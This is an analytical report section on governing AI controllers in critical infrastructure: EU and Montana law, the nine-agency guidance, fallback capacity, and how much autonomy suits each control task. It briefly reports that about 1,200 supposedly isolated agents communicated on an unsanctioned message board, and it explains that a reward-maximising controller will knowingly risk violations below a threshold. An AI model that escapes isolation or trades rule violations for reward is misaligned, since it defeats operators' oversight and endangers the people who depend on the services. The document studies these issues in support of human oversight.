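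A company can measure its fallback capacity by switching off the controller at one site for a shift, keeping the automation ready to restart, and counting how much work staff complete. It should repeat the test as the service grows. If NATS's busy rate rose from 800 plans an hour to 1,200 and staff could still enter only 60, its fallback capacity would fall from 7.5% to 5% of the busy rate.

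## What laws and official guidance require

The size of NATS's manual fallback became widely known only because an independent panel investigated its failure. Regulators could instead require companies to measure their fallbacks in advance. Three official texts deal directly with AI that runs infrastructure: the European Union's AI Act, guidance that nine security agencies published in December 2025, and Montana's Right to Compute Act. They differ in which controllers they cover, what oversight and fallback they require or recommend, and who checks compliance.

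### Which controllers the AI Act covers

Apart from its bans, the AI Act's strictest rules apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

The Act's preamble describes a safety component of infrastructure as one that directly protects equipment or people but is not needed for the infrastructure to function. In the town with the water tank, an AI system that monitors the pipes for dangerous pressure would fit this description. A system that decides when to pump is harder to classify because it is part of ordinary operation, even though the town depends on it more.

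The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* rewrote the legal definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component can qualify if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An AI system used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimisation, efficiency or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

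If a European waterworks bought a system like K-water's to save chemicals, the definition should cover it. The system's purpose is efficiency, which suggests that it is exempt, but the exception for dangerous failures should apply because too little coagulant can let parasites into the water supply. The company might reply that a separate turbidity cut-off removes the danger.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the category narrowly. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six functions that qualify, including detecting dangerous situations and supervising another safety system. The draft guidelines also cover only companies that a government has designated as critical entities. A large city's waterworks and a small town's could therefore run the same AI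 system under different rules.

The Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a help site for companies, gives examples on both sides of the line.

| Infrastructure | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load, stability or shutdown | Detecting anomalies and warning the control centre of a likely outage |
| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic flow without changing the lights |
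| Water and gas | Monitoring water pressure | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |

The two electricity examples are hard to tell apart because both systems look for anomalies and leave the decision to an operator. The Service Desk treats the second system as one precaution among several and reasons that a false warning would not cause an outage. A missed warning could do more harm if operators had come to rely on the system.

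Another example resembles part of Swissgrid's work. An AI system forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes while a person supervises it. The Service Desk accepts that a bad forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but says the system is not high-risk because it has no "direct link" to the potential harm. This reasoning fits cascades poorly, because most of their harm is indirect. (Swissgrid's autopilot also activates reserves, and Switzerland is outside the EU, so the example does not settle how EU authorities would class such a system.)

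These boundaries may still change. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, seven weeks before lawmakers signed the new definition. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December. The European Commission points out that even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

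### Oversight and the stop button

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
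- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Companies that use these systems must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a human does not have to approve every action. An automatic switch for Spain's shunt reactors, for example, might comply if a supervisor could monitor it and turn it off, even if there was very little time to do so.

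At a waterworks, even a safe halt interrupts the water supply. Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but neither it nor Article 14, which covers the stop button, requires a company to show that it can keep supplying water after someone presses the button.

Developers of infrastructure AI generally assess their own compliance. Only some biometric systems on the EU's high-risk list may need an outside assessor. National authorities can investigate later and order corrections. Companies register infrastructure systems with national authorities instead of in the EU's public database. This makes it harder for attackers to find information about the systems, but also harder for researchers to learn how many waterworks use the same model.

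Developers must report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it. A blackout that ends the next morning might not count as irreversible. Developers would still have to report a death that the AI system caused, but they would have ten days to do so.

### Late rules and exempt designs

The European Union postponed the start date of its rules for high-risk infrastructure AI from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

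Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so it extends to units sold later. If a developer lawfully sells one unit of a pump controller in November 2027, a private water company could install the same model in 2032 without having to meet the Article 14 duties, as long as the design is unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whatever their age.

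This gives developers a reason to leave an old design unchanged, including its faults. It is also unclear when retraining counts as a significant change of design. A learned controller retrained on new data may behave quite differently even if its software stays the same. Changes to conventional code can also alter a system's behaviour, as when NATS's rewritten software lost a safeguard.

### What the nine agencies advise

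CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) was written jointly by nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, but companies can also apply it to older automation. It covers far more controllers than the AI Act does because it makes no exception for software that only optimises. The guidance is voluntary, and nobody checks whether companies follow it.

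The guidance has four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Companies should learn how AI can fail, train their staff and settle who is responsible for what.
2. **Consider whether to use AI in operational technology.** They should first ask whether an established technology would do the job.
3. **Establish governance and assurance.** They should test AI away from live equipment before it controls anything, and keep testing it afterwards.
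4. **Build in oversight and failsafe practices.** They should monitor the AI, set safe limits and plan for its failure.

The agencies write that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of people and property. They advise companies to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They do not ban such control or name tasks for which human approval would be too slow.

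The guidance is firmer about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they can invent plausible but false information. Language models have improved since December 2025, and a company could use test results to argue that its model is now reliable enough. But the guidance doesn't specify what error rate would be acceptable. GridMind removes some of the risk by leaving calculations to a solver, though its misleading "converged" message shows that some remains.

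CISA and its partners also warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training operators to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or what they can see and hear. For example, if a turbidity meter at a waterworks is stuck, an operator could look at a glass of the water.

The advice on fallbacks is more specific than anything in the AI Act. Companies should:

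- make sure that every process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control
- decide in advance what drop in performance or safety will trigger that return
- add instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI to their emergency plans.

None of this specifies how much of the service should continue after the change. In the guidance's worked example, a company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The measures of success are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness. None of them covers how well the maintenance crew could work without the predictions.

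The agencies prefer one-way data flows, in which the control network sends readings out but gives the AI no lasting way in, so an attacker who takes over the AI cannot use it to reach the pumps. A company can easily follow this advice if the AI only forecasts demand or maintenance. But an AI that runs the pumps has to send commands, so the company would have to put it inside the control network or open a path into that network. A model in a distant data centre that adjusts pumps every few minutes would go against the agencies' preference, however well it had performed.

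Contracts with suppliers can make some of this advice enforceable. The agencies suggest requiring suppliers to disclose where their products contain AI, to notify the company if they find that the AI can act inappropriately, and to let the company disable it. Companies should also ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection. A waterworks with such a contract would be better prepared for an outage like Amazon's.

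### Montana's bill before and after

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly restricts the government's power to limit the private use of computers. The bill as introduced also contained a strong requirement for infrastructure, but the legislature replaced it with a much weaker one before passing the bill.

| | Bill as introduced | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any machine-learning system that wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility | Only "critical" AI, which makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one |
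| Human control | The company must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time" | Not required |
| Fallback | A plan to continue operating and keep control without the AI | Not required |
| Testing | The company must test its policy and review it every year | Not required |
| Risk management policy | Must include the fallback | Must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework |

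The Act lets a company write the policy "after deploying the system", so an AI controller can run a power station before the policy exists. It sets no deadline for the policy and names no agency to read it.

The Act also does not define "consequential decision". Colorado's 2024 AI law used the phrase for decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. If a court adopted that meaning, opening a valve might not count, and the requirement would cover very few infrastructure controllers.

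The policy could still be useful. One framework that companies may consider, from the US standards agency NIST, calls for ways to override or deactivate AI systems that do not perform as intended. A conscientious company would find in it much of what the legislature removed, but it only has to consider the framework. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) also lists "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a misprint for the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001.

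The change may also affect later rules. The Act allows the state to restrict computing only for a compelling reason and in a narrowly tailored way. The original bill gave the ability to return infrastructure to human control as an example of such a reason. The final version instead gives the example of ensuring that a facility has a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could still defend a rule requiring a manual fallback, but less easily now that the Act doesn't mention human control as an example.

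The original bill had weaknesses too. "Reasonable amount of time" could mean minutes or days, and the bill set no minimum level of service for a plan to "continue operations". In August 2023, for example, NATS continued operating at about 7.5% of its normal processing rate. The bill also required human control, although a simple automatic controller is often the better fallback.

The weaker version has been the main model available to other states. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, adopted a model Right to Compute Act based on Montana's. In 2025, Ohio legislators introduced House Bill 392, which also calls for a risk management policy.

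### Standards, an audit and a federal bill

CISA and its partners note that most international AI standards suit office computing better than operational technology. Two 2024 documents from the standards bodies ISO and IEC suit operational technology better than most, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety, describes how to use AI within a safety function and how to use conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls. The second approach is what this report calls operating limits. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information and contains no requirements a company could be certified against.

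ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers the controllability of automated AI systems, including how control passes from the AI to a person or another system and the resources the transfer uses. This is closely related to fallback, but even after a smooth transfer, whoever takes over may not be able to handle the workload, as NATS found.

New York has chosen to audit how its utilities use AI. Auditors can ask for facts that K-water and Swissgrid have not published, such as how often operators override the AI and when they last worked without it.

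The federal AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, concerns large AI developers rather than the companies that run infrastructure. Shutting down a developer's model could still affect infrastructure, because every service that relied on it would need its fallback at once.

### Fallback capacity and other sectors

None of these texts requires a company to measure its fallback capacity. Only one EU law, the 2022 directive on critical entities, clearly requires companies to consider the sectors that depend on them, and it is not about AI. Under the directive, most companies that a government designates as critical must assess how far other sectors depend on their service and how far they depend on other sectors. They must also plan for continuity and recovery, and national authorities can inspect them.

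| | Binding | Return to non-AI control | Measured fallback capacity | Services in other sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | From December 2027 | Only the ability to stop safely | No | Only through the draft's limit to critical entities |
| Nine agencies' guidance | No | Yes | No | Warns of cascades but gives no method |
| Montana's bill as introduced | Never became law | Yes | Testing, but no level of service | Companies must consider disruption from a shutdown |
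| Montana's Act | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU critical entities directive | Yes | Not specific to AI | No | Yes |

The two EU laws could work together. Suppose a waterworks learns through its risk assessment under the directive that the local hospital has a tank that holds two hours of water. When it installs an AI controller, it could use that figure to decide how quickly its fallback has to start. But the AI Act does not require the waterworks to do this, and the developer, who has most of the duties under the Act, may know nothing about the hospital.

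Regulators sometimes set measurable requirements for emergencies. California now gives robotaxi companies 30 seconds to answer calls from emergency services, and Spain plans to require four hours of mobile coverage in a blackout. A similar rule for AI controllers could require a company to report how much of its peak-hour workload it can handle without the AI, how soon its fallback starts and how long the fallback can last.

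### The case for flexible rules

A single minimum for manual operation would suit some services badly. If a regulator required every company to maintain 80% of normal service by hand, an electricity distributor with crews near its substations might manage it cheaply. NATS would have to hire about 200 people, and could probably protect passengers better by spending the money on a different automatic backup. A strict requirement for human control would have been even worse for Spain's reactors.

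Tests can also cause the failures they are meant to prepare for. Switching off a controller at one waterworks with a full tank is fairly safe, but switching one off at a national grid's control centre on a winter evening is not. Companies therefore need some freedom to choose where, when and how they test, including the option of using simulators.

Detailed rules for AI may also become outdated or discourage improvements. The EU had to rewrite its definition of a safety component before the high-risk rules applied. If only AI controllers must have a tested fallback, a company might keep worse conventional software to avoid paying for one. The failures at NATS, Rogers and Amazon involved no AI, so there is little reason to limit a fallback rule to AI.

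These are good arguments against prescribing the same fallback for every company, but weaker ones against requiring each company to measure its own. A regulator could let companies choose their own methods and targets, as long as they test their fallbacks, report the results and explain why that level is enough for the services that depend on them. Smaller companies could report less often. The results need not be public, since they would show attackers where a service is weakest. The regulator would still know which towns had a working fallback before an AI controller failed.

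## How much autonomy suits which control task

A company that has measured its fallback still has to decide which actions its controller may take alone. The answer should vary by task, because some tasks allow much less time than others. On the day of the Iberian blackout, Spain's operators had hours to choose which power stations to run, but only about a minute to switch on the shunt reactors that could have held down the voltage.

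The table compares ten tasks. AI orders balancing reserve in Switzerland, sets chemical doses in South Korea, drives cars in San Francisco and advises on outages in California. The rerouting took place only in simulations. People or conventional automation did the other tasks.

| Control task | Time available | Reversibility | Buffer | Fallback capacity | Shared causes | Dependent social functions |
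|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching reactors (Spain) | About a minute | Easy, until the grid collapses | Narrow voltage margin | Manual switching, too slow | Badly set protection at many plants | Most, through electricity |
| Ordering balancing reserve (Switzerland) | Minutes | An opposite order cancels it, at a cost | Faster reserves | Manual ordering, capacity unpublished | One system behind every order | Most, through electricity |
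| Rerouting power (simulated) | About ten minutes, or none in a severe overload | Easy, until lines disconnect | Time before an overloaded line disconnects | Untested | Controller and its safety check use the same grid data | Most, through electricity |
| Scheduling outages (California) | Hours | Easy, until work starts | Spare lines and power stations | Full manual review, about 40 staff hours a day | One tool screens every request | Most, through electricity |
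| Dosing coagulant (South Korea) | Hours | Dose yes, water already drunk no | Stored water | Manual dosing, capacity unpublished | One faulty sensor can mislead the AI and its checks | Drinking water, medical care |
| Passing dark junctions (San Francisco) | Seconds | A stop yes, a crash no | Almost none in a traffic lane | Remote workers, overwhelmed | One power cut affects all cars and the mobile network | Ambulances, firefighting, buses |
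| Changing router settings (Rogers) | No fixed deadline | Easy, while engineers can reach the routers | None | Almost none | Mobile and home phones used one core | Emergency calls, payments |
| Updating internet address records (Amazon) | Seconds | Repair took hours | Servers already running | Too many records to update by hand | Every copy had the same design | Company phone lines, online services |
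| Processing flight plans (Britain) | About two hours | A plan yes, a flight in the air no | Four hours of stored plans | 7% to 9% | Backup ran the same software | Travel, passengers' medical care |
| Restoring power (Ukraine) | Hours | Easy | Customers' own backup power | All customers within six hours | One attack cut off over 50 substations | Most, through electricity |

Control tasks with short deadlines need different precautions from those that can cause lasting harm. Reactor switching needs a fast controller, while coagulant dosing needs an independent check before the water leaves the plant.

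Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes five similar criteria for AI in software security: consequence, reversibility, time, verifiability and exposure to attackers. Ghanem measures time as the period available for a decision divided by the time a competent person needs to review it. If a voltage problem must be corrected within one minute and a review takes three, the ratio is a third and a person cannot review the decision in time to approve it. A result is verifiable if something independent of the AI can check it. A turbidity meter can check a coagulant dose within hours, but a bad outage schedule may go unnoticed until another line fails.

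Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of the five, because an error that can be undone causes only a limited loss. For infrastructure, that is too optimistic unless a buffer also keeps the service running during the repair. For example, engineers can restore a deleted router filter, but they can't go back and connect the emergency calls that failed in the meantime.

### Matching oversight to tasks

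In March 2026, Sharma and Pursiainen matched their four ways of dividing work between people and AI to kinds of task. In their scheme, split-second stabilisation needs no routine human role, while people should supervise predictive maintenance and steady operation, approve the restoration and reconfiguration of a service, and take command in crises. Sharma and Pursiainen based these matches on earlier literature and standards, so the operating record is a useful test of them.

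Spain's reactors support leaving people out of split-second stabilisation, but a deadline too short for a person does not mean that the available controller can do the task. The protection devices at Spanish power plants also acted without people, and they drove the collapse. Amazon's automation made updates faster than anyone could have approved them, and it emptied a vital record. Sharma and Pursiainen add the condition that the design and its safeguards must assure safety, and most of the difficulty lies in meeting it.

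Their criteria also conflict when a task is both urgent and dangerous, because high consequences call for approval while urgency calls for automation. Ghanem's solution is for an accountable person to approve a class of actions and its bounds in advance. For example, a Spanish operator could let a controller connect up to five reactors in one region, at most one every two seconds, before handing back control. The bounds have to cover the whole series, because five switchings that are each harmless can together pull the voltage too low.

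Supervision fits Swissgrid and K-water, whose staff could not properly review every order or dose. But Sharma and Pursiainen describe the supervisor's role as passive, and people are bad at passive watching. Steady operation can also end without an obvious signal, as when a French emergency request upset the costs of Swissgrid's autopilot. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives an air traffic example with a more active arrangement. Front-line controllers can override the AI in their own sector at any moment, while supervisors monitor the tools' performance and the controllers' workload across sectors. A water company could likewise have plant operators answer alarms while an engineer reviews the week's doses at every plant. The engineer might notice a slow drift that no single dose would reveal.

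Human approval suited the restoration of Ukraine's grid, where crews had hours and each breaker was a separate decision. The Rogers outage is a good argument for requiring approval of reconfiguration too, since the company's risk software had exempted the change that caused it from senior review. But restoration includes tasks with very different deadlines. When engineers restart a grid after a blackout, a person can approve connecting the next town, but equipment has to balance supply and demand automatically in the seconds that follow. It is therefore better to match oversight to each task than to a phase such as "restoration".

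Approval fails in another way when requests arrive together, as they did from San Francisco's robotaxis. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, requires the wait for a person to be shorter than the time in which someone can still undo the action. If the queue is too long, the system refuses the request. Without such a limit, *SARC* argues, waiting is "not human oversight; it is deferred autonomy". Refusal is a sensible default for the purchasing software used to test *SARC*, but a robotaxi that is refused permission to move blocks the street.

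*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Slowing down California's outage requests does little harm, because they can often wait until the next day. Cars stopped in traffic need help immediately, so the company must add reviewers or reduce the number of requests. The paper also recommends inserting known errors into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. If California's grid company planted ten unsafe outage requests a month and reviewers missed four, it would know that its human review was less reliable than it had seemed.

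Human command suits crises that last for hours and force someone to choose who loses service. British managers made such a choice when they cut flights, as did Californian operators when they ordered rotating blackouts. Spain's crisis, however, was over in 90 seconds, so people could have commanded it only beforehand, for instance by deciding how automatic equipment should respond to a rapid voltage rise. Sharma and Pursiainen also acknowledge that stress, information overload and bias impair human judgement in a crisis, and they recommend simulations and exercises. Those exercises should include a communications failure, because Rogers' engineers could hardly command a network when they could not phone one another.

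### The argument for more autonomy

People who favour more autonomy argue that some tasks are too fast for humans, that some are too complex, and that humans make mistakes.

The voltage rise in Spain is strong evidence for the premise about speed. The best objection is that fixed rules are also fast, and ENTSO-E considered the remedies for Spain's blackout already technically feasible. The need for speed therefore justifies automation, but it justifies AI only when no simple rule works across the likely range of faults. A company can also gain time for human decisions with a larger tank or battery, although it would need an enormous buffer to slow a voltage collapse.

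Steiner cites complexity as a reason for Swissgrid's autopilot, and the simulated grid also had far more possible switchings than a person could try. But software can search the options quickly and still leave the decision to a person, who often has minutes to make it. Human approval is useful if the operator can judge the proposal. Otherwise, it adds delay and little safety, and it would be better to let the AI act within limits and measure the result independently.

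Good evidence also supports the premise about human error. Staff at Rogers deleted the wrong filter, and staff in Milwaukee failed to control the turbidity that preceded a huge outbreak. But automation may replace one kind of error with another. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) associates manual operation with human error and slow reactions, fixed rules with failures in unforeseen cases, and AI agents with model drift and poor coordination. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation may expand the problems with human operators rather than remove them. People can still make errors when they write the rules, choose the training data and set the permissions.

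The useful evidence would be error rates for people and AI on the same task under the same conditions. Waymo, Swissgrid and K-water have not published such rates for the tasks in the table.

### The argument for less autonomy

On the other side, Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems can handle uncertainty that fits a statistical model, but that crises often bring novel events that don't fit one. Learned controllers showed this weakness on the simulated grid, but their failures are weak evidence about the newest AI agents, which adapt better to context. People also struggle with unfamiliar events, as British engineers did when one flight plan kept stopping their software. Companies should test people and AI on the same unfamiliar events before assuming that either will do better.

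Shared-cause failure is a more serious concern, because it can defeat the checks that are supposed to make autonomy safe. Ghanem gives a way to measure it. Let *a* be the chance that a controller errs in a given situation and *c* the chance that its checker misses the error. The chance that a bad command gets through is

average of *a* × average of *c* + covariance of *a* and *c*.

The covariance is positive when the controller and the checker do badly in the same situations. As an invented example, suppose one day in ten is stormy. On calm days, the controller errs 0.1% of the time and the checker misses 1% of errors. On stormy days, these rates are 10% and 50%. Multiplying the average rates gives an estimate of one bad command getting through about every 1,550 days. The true figure is one every 200 days, almost eight times as often, because both do worse in storms.

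People and ordinary software share weaknesses too, as Britain's flight-plan system and its backup did. In an experiment Ghanem cites, 27 separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. Companies can choose more independent checks. Combining different AI models helps, but in another of Ghanem's examples it gave less than half the improvement that full independence would have given. A turbidity meter is a better check because it shares none of the AI's training. A human approver is more independent if the company asks for their judgement before showing them the AI's answer, though this takes longer.

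Loss of skill matters most where people must take over if the automation fails. Regular practice is the usual remedy, but it helps little when there is too much work to do by hand, as there was with Britain's flight plans.

The last premise is that a failure harms people outside the company's own service, such as a patient at home on a ventilator. This is true, but a slow or mistaken human decision can harm the same patient. Such harms therefore count under every arrangement, and they favour less autonomy only if autonomy causes more of them. There is little evidence on whether AI makes failures more likely to spread. Thapa and colleagues classed only 23 of the 226 sources they reviewed as relevant to spread between systems, and they call the evidence sparse.

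### How losses in other sectors can reverse the choice

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed an expected-value test for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It combines how often each one misses a failure or raises a false alarm with how common failures are and what each outcome costs. A simpler version can compare degrees of autonomy:

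expected yearly loss = failures per year × loss per failure + yearly cost of delay.

Suppose a waterworks is deciding how its AI should set coagulant doses. The numbers here are invented. If the AI acts alone, the plant sends out unsafe water once in ten years. With human approval, this happens once in 25 years, but slower dosing costs €300,000 a year. If the AI acts alone but a separate meter shuts a valve when the water is cloudy, the plant sends out unsafe water about once in 33 years, but needless shutdowns cost €200,000 a year.

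Each failure costs the company €2 million. It costs hospitals, businesses and residents another €8 million, which the company does not pay.

| Arrangement | Failures per year | Yearly cost of delay | Expected loss to the company | Expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI acts alone | 0.10 | €0 | €200,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Human approval | 0.04 | €300,000 | €380,000 | €700,000 |
| AI with separate cut-off | 0.03 | €200,000 | €260,000 | €500,000 |

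Letting the AI act alone is the cheapest choice for the company but the most expensive for everyone together. Approval is better than unchecked autonomy when the failures it avoids would cost more than the delay. This requires 0.06 times the loss per failure to exceed €300,000, which means a total loss above €5 million per failure. The company bears only €2 million of that loss. A regulator could correct this by making the company pay for more of the harm or by requiring the cut-off.

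Counting other people's losses can also favour autonomy. If slow approvals sometimes forced the plant to reduce its output, costing customers €400,000 a year, the total cost of approval would rise to €1.1 million, slightly more than that of unchecked autonomy. In San Francisco, the delay itself obstructed ambulances and fire crews.

The failure rate is the hardest number to find. A plant that fails on average once every 10 years has a 37% chance of going ten years without a failure, and one that fails on average once every 25 years has a 67% chance. Ten years without a failure is therefore weak evidence of which rate a plant has. Pooling near misses from many plants would help. Because the largest failures are rare, a company should also repeat the calculation with a much larger loss per failure.

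### Proposals for bounding autonomy

In August 2026, Thapa and colleagues proposed "bounded deployment" as the default for high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions. Under this approach, the company limits what the AI may do, what it can connect to and how far the effects of a mistake can spread. It gives the AI narrow permissions, isolates it from other equipment, prepares ways to undo its actions and requires approval for some actions.

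At a waterworks, the AI might read every sensor but change only the coagulant dose, and only between 8 and 25 milligrams per litre. It would have no connection to the cut-off valve. If two turbidity meters disagreed, a fixed rule would set the dose instead. These numbers are invented, and engineers would need to set the real limits for each plant.

Thapa and colleagues would judge such a system by how long it takes to contain unsafe behaviour once it starts, including the time people need to interpret an alarm and decide what to do. An accurate detector would fail this test if it were in the wrong place. Suppose cloudy water takes two hours to reach the meter, and the valve closes a minute later. The company has contained the fault if the meter is upstream of the storage tank, but not if the water reaches homes in only an hour.

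The proposal is still a research agenda and has no results from a working plant. Its approval gates could also cause the queues and delays that made approval unsuitable elsewhere. The gates suit an unusual dose or a software update better than routine commands.

In ExxonMobil's July 2026 framework for how a company decides what to permit, Zheng and colleagues have reviewers start at the highest level of autonomy the system is capable of and move down until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the developers have to redesign the system.

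The company has given two working systems one level less autonomy than they are capable of. One finds gaps in data from drilling sensors and can start jobs to repair them. It could run the whole process alone, but a bad repair could corrupt other data, so a person supervises it and approves consequential actions. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It could carry out tasks itself, but the company limits it to giving advice because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

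Separating ability from permission prevents a more capable model from gaining authority automatically. It also lets the company reduce the AI's autonomy when conditions worsen without reassessing its ability. The weakness is that the company decides which risks are acceptable. Zheng and colleagues tie permission to the accountability an organisation is willing to assume, and the invented waterworks would accept an arrangement that cost everyone else €800,000 a year. Infrastructure reviewers therefore need to know how much dependent services could lose before choosing a level of autonomy.

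### Why limits belong outside the controller

Limits written in a policy document protect nobody if the controller is technically able to exceed them. For example, METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

Training a controller to avoid violations is not enough either. *SARC* demonstrates this with a choice between a safe action worth nothing and a risky one that gains *G* but has a probability *p* of a violation with penalty *M*. A controller that maximises its expected reward will take the risk whenever

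*p* < *G* / (*G* + *M*).

If the gain is €1,000 and the penalty €1 million, the controller accepts any risk below about one in 1,000. If it faces a risk of one in 2,000 every five minutes, it will take that risk about 105,000 times a year and cause more than 50 violations while working as designed. A larger penalty lowers the threshold but never removes it, and very large penalties can make training unstable.

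An external limit rejects the forbidden command regardless of the expected reward. *SARC* therefore bars developers from placing a hard limit only in a language model's instructions, where the model may misinterpret it. At the waterworks, the dosing pump's own control unit could refuse anything above 25 milligrams per litre. The AI must also have no permission to reprogram that unit and no other way to control the pump.

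External limits protect only against harms that someone foresaw. A dose of 12 milligrams can be within the limits and still far too low in a storm, so the plant also needs the meter on the finished water. Limits can also cause damage, as Spain's protection devices did, so engineers should test how many sites would shut down together.

### An arrangement for each task

These considerations lead to different arrangements for the ten tasks. The arrangements are judgements based on a small number of cases, and better evidence about error rates could change them.

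| Control task | Who acts | What people decide | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching reactors | Automatic controller | Limits, in advance | Simple rule at each site |
| Ordering balancing reserve | AI | Unusually large orders | Manual ordering, practised regularly |
| Rerouting power | Operator, on AI advice | Each switching | Operators' existing procedures |
| Scheduling outages | Staff, on AI advice | Each request | Full manual review |
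| Dosing coagulant | AI | Unusual doses | Cut-off valve, stored water and manual dosing |
| Passing dark junctions | Car | One instruction per region | Pulling over to the kerb |
| Changing router settings | Engineer or AI agent | Each change to the core | Separate repair network |
| Updating address records | Automatic controller | Any change that empties a record in use | Last working record |
| Processing flight plans | Automatic software | Plans the software rejects | Different software for routine flights |
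| Restoring power | Crews and automatic balancing | Each reconnection | Hand-operated breakers and independent phones |

The right level of autonomy is least certain for robotaxis, because Waymo has not published enough results to show whether more freedom at dark junctions would prevent more harm than it caused. Rerouting power is the most likely candidate for more autonomy, because its actions are easy to reverse and a solver can check them first. A grid company would first need to see that the AI can cope with faulty sensors and unfamiliar conditions, and that operators can take over successfully when it fails.
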